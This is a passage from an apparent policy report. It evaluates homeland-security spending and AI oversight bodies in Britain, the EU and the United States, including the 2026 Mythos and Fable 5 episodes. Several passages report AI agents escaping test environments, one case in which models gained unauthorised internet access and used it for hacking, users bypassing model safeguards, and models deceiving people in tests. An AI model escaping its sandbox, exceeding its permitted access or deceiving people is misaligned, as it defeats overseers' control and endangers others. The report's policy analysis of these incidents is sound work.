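| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 333 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September | $200 billion | About 1 a year | 1 every 2.7 years |
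| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

The known plots fall far short of these numbers. Mueller and Stewart count 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States from 11 September 2001 to the end of 2017. The authorities broke up 97 of them, or about six a year, and most of the plotters were inept. The Cato Institute (2022), a think tank that favours smaller government and where Mueller is a fellow, valued each life at $15 million and calculated that the spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Terrorists of all kinds have killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since the 2001 attacks.

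### Deterrence and very large attacks

The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argues in *How Do We Know If Security Measures Work Against Terrorists?* (2014) that the most important effect of security is deterring attacks, but that "it is difficult to count things that don't occur." Teams that try to smuggle weapons past airport screeners can measure how often screeners catch them, but not how many real attackers were deterred.

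Mueller and Stewart credit passengers and crew with stopping the shoe bomber of 2001 and the Detroit bomber of 2009. Jenkins points out that both men's bombs malfunctioned, and that airport screening was the reason the bombs had to be small and hard to detect. Both explanations are probably right, which makes it hard to divide the credit between screening and the people on board.

If the extra spending has to stop 150 Boston-sized attacks a year, and the authorities break up about six plots a year, it would have to deter roughly 24 Boston-sized attacks for every plot they discover. Jenkins notes that the United States had 50 to 60 terrorist bombings a year in the 1970s, so even preventing a return to the worst years on record would fall well short of 150.

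Some deterred attackers choose another target. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call this risk transfer, and an evaluator who looks only at the protected building will miss it. Mueller and Stewart go further, doubting that security deters many determined terrorists, because shopping malls and crowds are always available as targets. They add that few plots occurred in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. That is a fair point, although al-Qaeda was also losing its base in Afghanistan at the time.

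Very large attacks are a more serious objection, since a handful could account for much of the total harm. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. Excluding the 11 September attacks, they fitted curves to the sizes of the others and estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of an attack that large over the 40 years. The attack was therefore not the aberration some people call it.

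Spread evenly, those odds amount to one such attack worldwide every 90 to 340 years, while the American spending would have to stop one every 2.7 years. The estimate is uncertain. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the model and the assumed number of attacks. Even 94 per cent in a decade means only one attack every three and a half years. These figures come from a world that already had police and airport checks, so the risk without any security would be higher.

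The objection is strongest for losses larger than any in the data. If another 11 September would lead to wars costing $3 trillion, the extra spending would pay for itself by preventing one such attack every 40 years. For a nuclear bomb in New York, it would have to prevent one every 67 years. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear those outcomes should spend on securing nuclear material and avoiding overreaction, not on general protection. I think this is persuasive about how to spend the money, but it implies that the total could be justified if the money went to the right places.

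Mueller and Stewart's own figures support judging each programme separately. Hardened cockpit doors look cost-effective. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year and would pay for itself by averting one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years or so. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, and Mueller and Stewart think these measures reduced the risk negligibly. None of this shows whether Congress was right to merge 22 agencies into one department, because most of the money could have been spent without the merger.

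### Why the record misleads

Governments tend to give a new body more money, better staff and a new structure at once, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. Michael Sheehan, who ran counterterrorism for the New York police, thought most of the successes after 2001 came from capacity that already existed. "The big wins had little to do with the new programs," he wrote, in a passage that Mueller and Stewart quote.

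A comparison group helps, as it did with the companies that ARPA-E rejected, but a country has only one homeland security system. Comparisons between countries are unreliable. According to Mueller and Stewart, Britain spends less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, relative to its size. Its residents were about three times as likely as Americans to die from terrorism between 2002 and 2016. That could mean that American spending works, or that Britain faces a greater threat, as Mueller and Stewart think.

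Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. The public could not credit the CORONA satellites with ending the missile gap until the government declassified them in 1995. Officials often say they have foiled many plots they can't discuss, and some may be telling the truth. But when the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked for examples, even in general terms, she got none. Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer who had access to the secret files, says he saw no significant plot that the government had stopped and kept secret.

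The history of fusion centers shows how secrecy can hide an institution's failure. These state and local offices, partly funded by the Department of Homeland Security, share intelligence between Washington and the police. Department officials credited them with helping to uncover Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). A Senate subcommittee then read 13 months of the centers' reports, covering the period when the FBI broke up the plot. It found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt one.

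The department had known about the problems. FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reports that a 2010 assessment found sweeping deficiencies in the centres, but the department did not give it to Congress, and officials at first denied that it existed when the subcommittee asked for it. Officials publicly called the centres "a major force multiplier", while one insider described some of their intelligence as "a bunch of crap", according to *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors* by POGO, a group that investigates government waste.

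The subcommittee examined what the centres sent to Washington, so it may have missed help they gave to local police. But nobody had set up a way to find out. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Value of Terrorism Prevention Centers Remains Unproven*, Senator Tom Coburn complained that after seven years, "we still cannot tell" whether the centres were making anyone safer.

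Success stories have some value, as the technical director's account of the Air Force's detection office shows. Such an account is more credible if outsiders confirm the main facts or if it includes details that reflect badly on the agency. A list of successes that omits the total number of attempts deserves the most suspicion.

Histories also favour agencies that lasted. Few of the closed agencies that Lewis counted have had their histories written, and efforts to copy DARPA rest largely on studies of DARPA itself. Suppose 80 per cent of surviving research agencies hired managers on short terms. That would not be evidence that short terms helped them last if 80 per cent of closed agencies had done the same.

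### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest for judging whether a body can anticipate or detect a surprise.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored against rivals on the same questions | IARPA's tournament | Omits questions nobody asked |
| Dated detections that outsiders can confirm | Debris from the first Soviet test | Comes after the event |
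| Comparison with a similar group that lacked the body's help | ARPA-E's winners and rejected applicants | Hidden differences between the groups |
| Counts of frequent small failures over time | Reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island | Other changes in the same years |
| An inquiry into one failure | The 9/11 Commission | Hindsight |
| The body's own success stories | Fusion centers and the subway plot | Failures left out |
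| A quiet period | No second 11 September | Likely even without the body |
| Reputation | Britain's pandemic planning in 2019 | May rest on untested plans |
| Survival | The Department of Homeland Security | Depends mostly on politics |

Scored forecasts and dated detections come first because an agency can't change them afterwards to look better. They show that the agency is good at its job, but not that the country needed it, since someone else might have done as well. The comparison groups in the third row are better evidence of whether it was needed, so a strong evaluation would use both kinds of evidence.

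The fourth row is often the most practical, because small failures are common enough to count. The Department of Homeland Security, which could not estimate terrorism risks, had good methods for natural disasters, according to a 2010 National Research Council review cited by Mueller and Stewart. The reviewers noted that the department had extensive data on these disasters and had checked its methods against it.

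Survival is the weakest evidence that an institution worked, because politicians close good offices, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment, and keep bad ones. Congress kept funding fusion centers after its own investigators found no terrorist plot that the centers had helped stop.

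## What governments have built for AI since 2023

The bodies governments have created for AI are too new to have long records of scored forecasts or counts of small failures, but they have faced one hard test. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company decided not to release it to the public. By then Britain and the United States had both had government testing bodies for more than two years, but the two governments reacted very differently.

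### The bodies that followed ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Most ministers, unlike researchers, had not followed the earlier years of progress in such models.

Britain reacted first, announcing a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. In November, while hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park, it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The same week, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards. The European Union was already negotiating an AI Act, originally planned for narrower systems. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models like GPT-4, and in 2024 the European Commission set up an AI Office to enforce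 them.

The British institute now receives about $80 million a year, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. It has no power to stop a model's release. Companies voluntarily give it early access to their models, and it runs its own tests and publishes many of the results. Its best early decision was probably to start measuring before ministers had a particular model to worry about. According to *That Mythos Moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute has used the same tests of AI models' hacking skill since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with older ones.

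The EU's AI Office has more legal power. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document what the models can do and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious harm to public health or security across the European market, as Just Security explains. The act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the company then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Officials chose this threshold beforehand, as the Air Force did with its alarm level for radioactive filters, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can also demand access to a model. Its strongest power is only a few months old: the act as passed allows it to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover from August 2026. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, some of whom promote the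 use of AI in Europe, so the office both regulates and promotes AI, a milder version of the double duty that the Atomic Energy Commission handled badly.

### An American institute with three names

In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover every leading company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An order by President Biden had also set up a scheme for companies to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 shocked Washington, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation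 (CAISI), and its duties came to include assessing foreign models. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The centre had three heads in the four months when the government most needed its advice about Anthropic's new model. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

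### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 companies and organisations access so that they could fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it judged the model a step up from earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps, and noted that AI hacking skills had already been improving quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute's work gave British ministers an independent check on Anthropic's account, which was useful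 because some people suspected the company of exaggerating the danger.

In Washington, access depended on an official's agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the situation two weeks after the announcement. The table also shows what access the British institute and the agencies' technology chiefs had.

| Body | Its job | Its position in late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for the British government | Early access, and a published test |
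| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks | Using the model |
| CAISI | Tests models for the Commerce Department | Reportedly testing it |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies, power plants and banks defend themselves | A briefing from Anthropic, but no access |
| Technology chiefs of civilian agencies | Run the government's ordinary networks | No White House briefing, by some of their accounts |

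The NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that most needed to know about new ways of attacking civilian networks, had no access to the model.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The White House had still not given the agency clear guidance on using the model. At about the same time, a White House official called access "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

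Nobody has publicly explained the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, about 70 times CAISI's annual funding. Axios could not establish whether this slowed CISA down, but the cuts did affect its relations with industry. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) complained that companies no longer knew whom to give threat information to.

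The technology chiefs of other agencies were angrier with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. Five people described their complaints to Washington Technology for *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One spoke of a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, and another said, "Nobody briefed us." Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs itself in early May. OpenAI, the other leading company, also set the terms on which officials could use its equivalent model. It showed the model to about 50 federal staff in April, and agencies that wanted it went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

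The office did not comment, but one of the five partly defended it, telling Washington Technology that the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that not every agency was frustrated. The person also said the model was not "some magical silver bullet", because staff would still have to check each flaw it found and decide what to do. Other organisations were mostly using the model to scan their own networks, so an agency without people to repair the flaws would have gained little from finding them.

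Anthropic had taken the information to the right agencies within weeks. The failure came later, when nobody with authority decided which civilian agencies should have the model or what they should do with it. This resembles the Detroit case of 2009, in which several offices had the reports but none had the job of following them up.

### A secret benchmark and a 30-day window

The Trump administration came into office promising to remove rules on AI. After Mythos, the administration was "caught flat-footed by a capability jump", according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, a commentary from the think tank AEI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic official, suggested that companies should have to prove such models safe before release, as drug makers do. By that evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had disowned the idea. Trump postponed an order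 on the subject for some weeks before signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary procedure. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop together. If the model qualifies, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners jointly with the government. The order rules out any compulsory licence. It also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.

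An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days may be enough for testers who are ready. Staff at the British institute reported a weakness in the safeguards of another Anthropic model after a few hours' access and two more days of work. But 30 days is much too short for an agency that has to negotiate access first. If CISA took as long to get a model under the new procedure as it took to get Mythos, the 30 days would end almost five weeks before its staff could start.

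The order also added duties without new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funds for the next financial year. It also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The government was short of people too, and the order called for more hiring through the Tech Force, a recruitment scheme for technical staff. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the scheme had brought in only ten people by then.

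The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. In favor of the arrangement, the Air Force benefited in 1949 from having one office responsible for finding foreign nuclear tests, but outside scientists checked that office's findings before Truman announced them. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, it may also sometimes want to keep an ability that a purely defensive agency would want to warn people about.

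The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to carry out the assessments, with the agencies making the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. Adding an assessor would use up part of the 30 days, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

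On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but would not describe it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government was working out secret safety measures with companies and that lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc".

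### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, while agencies were still designing the voluntary procedure, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the company's stronger model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a publicly released model derived from Mythos, with safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply in time.

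The order treated the models as a controlled export, and the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. Officials worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The British institute had publicly reported progress in bypassing them on 9 June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the Wall Street Journal traced the order to a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the stronger model's abilities through Fable 5, and that Anthropic was to blame for releasing it in that state. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that other models on the market posed the same risk,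 and that it did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

On 26 June the department let a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes the terms announced by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under which Anthropic would look for security risks itself, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious use. It also says that the department "strong-armed" the company.

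CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the centre found both sets "extraordinarily strong". Its finding on the old safeguards is odd, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had taken the model offline because of them. The testers may have judged the safeguards as a whole while senior officials were worried about one gap. Outsiders can't tell, because the only public account of the finding comes from the company whose safeguards were tested.

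Critics asked what rules the government had followed. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Transformer asked who gets to switch a model off, and on what evidence. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, found the order "baffling" because the government was cutting off allies while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. Just Security pointed out in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Biden's abandoned reporting scheme was meant to reveal this kind of risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought the trouble on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders.

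To its credit, the government responded within days to a warning it took seriously, and the response could be reversed. That would have been impossible with DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could copy. Lawfare's main argument against relying on improvised decisions is that officials cannot switch off a model once a company has published its weights.

The June order also put pressure on companies to comply with voluntary requests, since they had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's model. That month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers after the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants had similarly backed INPO's private inspectors, but plant owners knew the commission's rules.

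### One page and four leaders

The next set of institutions followed reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped their makers' control. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and asked for "tremendous self-policing". Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timetable, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

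INPO also began as industry self-policing, but every American nuclear company soon joined and accepted its inspections and grades. The accord doesn't provide for inspections or grades, but it could still lead to something stronger, because INPO's powers took years to develop.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. It has no legal basis, budget or place in the government's structure, and answers to Trump and Wiles. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

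The force has weaker formal powers than the director's office that Congress created in 2004, which draws up a budget. But the force's four leaders have powers in their other jobs. Kupor's office runs the Tech Force and could hire the testers that every American body lacks. Michael has research money, and Ferguson can demand documents from companies. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation gives him information the others need, but companies may speak less freely to a coordinator who is investigating them.

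CAISSI, which employs the government's own specialist testers, is outside this group. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre officially belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is some precedent for this, since Killian's scientists got the U-2 approved because Eisenhower trusted them. But Killian's panel also had the right to see every defence project and to get written answers from agencies, which an informal arrangement does not give CAISSI's staff.

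### Secrecy, speed and outside checks

The table compares the main bodies as they stood in the autumn of 2026.

| Body | Access to models | Staff and money | Independence | Publication | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early, if companies agree | More than 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | Inside a ministry, but separate from the companies and their regulators | Regular test results | None over releases |
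| EU AI Office | Can demand it by law | About 140 staff planned | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | Rules and threshold are public | Fines, since August 2026 |
| CAISSI | By agreement with companies | $10 million a year; no permanent head | Informally answers to the White House | Stopped by August 2026 | None of its own |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, if companies agree | Large existing staff; no new money | Helps set the standard and applies it | Classified | Decides which models count, but can't block them |
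| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | No budget | Answers to the president | None required | Only what its leaders have in their other jobs |

The administration defends this approach mostly on grounds of speed. According to the June order, the United States leads in AI partly because the government refuses to hold companies back with "overly burdensome regulation". A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense" balance between innovation and security. Speed matters because a new version of a model can be noticeably better within a month, as the British tests of Mythos showed. A licensing system might also slow careful companies without affecting foreign ones.

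The order gives no reason for keeping the benchmark secret, but a published test of hacking ability could show attackers which models to use and help companies train models to score just below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service warns that spies would target a government store of sensitive details about models, which is a reason to let few people see it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the order for combining a classified standard with a single official who makes the final decision. If the NSA director wrongly cleared a model, the public would probably learn of it only after an attack. If he wrongly flagged one, its maker would have no published standard to appeal to. Congress asked in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing.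 By then, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The British institute's practice weakens the argument for keeping everything secret. In its reports on Mythos, the institute described how far the model got in simulated attacks and how it compared with earlier models, without explaining how to carry out an attack. The reports were dated, so anyone can later check whether the institute saw a danger in time. An American centre could publish results in the same detail while keeping the test questions classified.

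However, the British reports depend on Anthropic and OpenAI granting the institute early access, and the order of 12 June showed that the US government can withdraw it. Most of the institute's testers are foreign nationals, so they would have been among the people Anthropic had to cut off from Fable 5. One of them had reported a weakness in the model three days earlier. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight."

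## Preparing a government for the next AI capability jump

No federal law entitles American officials to examine a new AI model before its release, so their access depends on agreements that a company can decline. A plan for the next capability jump (a rise in AI ability that is larger or earlier than planners expected) has to account for that weakness.

### How far the older cases apply

In 1946 the US government owned the atomic bomb, and in the 1960s ARPA paid for much of the best computing research. Today private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. Governments also have less time. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, but rivals can match a leading AI model within months, according to an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

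Companies often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a spy who learned everything a rival's engineers knew would still miss abilities the engineers had not found.

For the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies. The last row below, added for this report, applies his criteria to the leading AI models.

| Technology | Serious risk to safety or security | Hard to enter the field | Physical things to control | What happened |
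|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Uranium, tests, missiles | Ten countries have built bombs; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Internet | Not at first | Less and less | Cables and servers | Engineers and private bodies set most of the standards |
| Encryption | Yes | No | Almost none | US export controls failed to stop it spreading |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Cells and patients | Scientists kept to a voluntary pause in the 1970s; one in China broke the rules on human embryos in 2018 |
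| Leading AI models | Yes | Yes to train, no to copy | Specialised chips | Undecided |

Vermeer recommends nuclear-style control only for AI that is dangerous, expensive and easy to monitor. If the risks are small, he thinks light rules like the internet's are enough. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he recommends building agreement among researchers, as geneticists did, and warns that aggressive controls could fail as they did for encryption.

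While a company is training and testing an AI model, few others can afford to do the same, and a government can monitor the work easily because it knows whom to ask. Once anyone can download the model and copy it cheaply, or a rival has matched it, controls on its maker achieve little. Powers over companies are therefore most useful before release. After that, safety depends mainly on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

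Vermeer is modest about such comparisons and quotes a remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half." His 2024 point that AI disasters lacked the concrete detail of nuclear war scenarios is already out of date, because Britain's testers have since watched a model complete simulated attacks on computer networks.

### Access before release

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), published five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the think tank CNAS urged the government to build three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness for incidents. CNAS expected voluntary sharing by companies to become insufficient as they had more to lose from being open. It wanted the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and keep it in reserve.

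A reserve plan costs little to prepare, but a president can enforce it only with powers that Congress has granted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls, a tool for limiting foreign sales, to deal with a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. A useful reserve plan would include a drafted bill that states who may demand access to a model, for how long, and what the testers may do with it.

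A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get the department's approval before releasing them. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department existed and had written its safety rules. The bill would also ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability across fields or could destroy humanity.

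The bill would end the dependence on goodwill. Some in the technology industry object to a US pause without an international agreement, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, called for "a more measured approach". The pause would last until a new department had hired its staff and finished its rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security was still struggling with its merger two decades later. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities, including the capacity to deceive humans. Researchers have seen existing models deceive people in tests, so the ban might cover products on sale today.

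### Testers who can interpret the results

Access to models is of little use to an agency without people who know how to test them. CNAS proposes making CAISI, now CAISSI, the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly. The centre has the right specialists, but a president can redirect it at will. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points out that the government dismantled and repurposed the centre's predecessor in less than two years.

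AI companies now test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private testing firms, help pay them from an industry fee, and decide which firm tests which model. Testers would have less reason to soften their findings because they could not lose a client by reporting bad news. The federation prefers this to a purely governmental tester partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

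The same decisions would affect the clearinghouse, which needs government oversight. The fee would also be optional, so the least careful companies could stay out unless customers or insurers required an independent test. Still, accrediting several firms in advance would give officials more people to call on in an emergency.

Wallsten wants an independent institute with about 14 scholars, $12 million a year and an endowment that no funder could take back. He bases the proposal on RAND, because its researchers worked out ideas such as deterrence and crisis stability over about 15 years of the early nuclear age. His scholars would study companies and governments and would not need access to AI models, so they could explain why a safety rule had failed but could not tell whether a new model was dangerous. The proposed budget is slightly larger than CAISSI's, mainly because CAISSI's is small.

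### Reporting near misses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and used it for hacking. CNAS calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. CNAS's 2025 plan recommended a permanent system for reviewing incidents, along with legal protection for employees who report dangers.

Regulators would need companies to report the number of test runs as well as the number of escapes, because three escapes in 3,000 runs would be more alarming than three in 3 million. Companies would also need to describe which safeguards had failed and which had held, so that analysts could estimate how close each incident came to serious harm, as they do for nuclear plants.

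Companies may hesitate to report mistakes to an agency that is investigating them, as the Federal Trade Commission now is. The United States reduced this problem in aviation in 1976 by having NASA, which can't punish anyone, collect pilots' confidential reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report this way.

An industry body could collect such reports for AI. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the White House plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The nuclear industry's version, INPO, worked with a regulator behind it that could close plants. Wallsten's evidence about AI companies acting alone is discouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an unconditional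 promise not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards, citing competition as a reason. In a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, the best overall safety grade among seven leading companies was a C+.

### Powers and money agreed in advance

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock say they think governments can prepare to regulate AI without regulating it yet. They recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protections, capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that an agency can update faster than Congress can amend a law. They expect these measures to cost companies very little, since taxpayers would bear most of the expense. They want governments to start early mainly because institutions take a long time to build, and governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably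 be too late.

The British pandemic stockpile and the American smallpox vaccine are good evidence for starting early, but Winter and Bullock go too far in claiming that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, would be worth its cost. That claim would justify a bad merger as well as a good laboratory, and money spent on the merger cannot go to the laboratory. Flexible powers can also be misused, because officials who can quickly redefine a dangerous model can also apply the label to the models of a company they dislike.

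CNAS's contingency plans are a narrower way to prepare. For each likely scenario, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, officials would agree on their options in advance. Giving each plan a budget and a named decision maker would avoid two weaknesses that Britain discovered in 2020. Publishing the conditions for using a power would make abuse easier to spot, although officials might have to keep some technical thresholds secret.

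Waiting also has a political drawback. Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander, who describes regulating a new industry as a race in which policymakers learn more as they wait, but the industry gains more power to shape the rules in its favour.

### Reserves and rehearsals

Few agencies can keep dozens of AI specialists waiting for an emergency. A reserve of people from universities, national laboratories and accredited testing firms would cost much less, but the government would need to give them security clearances, agree their pay and settle conflicts of interest before calling them up. INPO's teams included inspectors lent by other companies for a single visit, which shows that an industry can spare experts for short periods. AI companies compete more fiercely, so a reserve would probably have to rely less on their current employees.

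CNAS recommends regular exercises for government, companies and non-profits, updated instructions for handling AI incidents, and contacts with other countries, including rivals. Exercises can replace action, as Exercise Alice did in Britain. A more demanding drill would give an agency a model it had never used and measure how long staff took to gain access to it, find a known weakness and warn the owner of an affected network. Officials could compare that time with the following year's.

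### The case for ordinary policy

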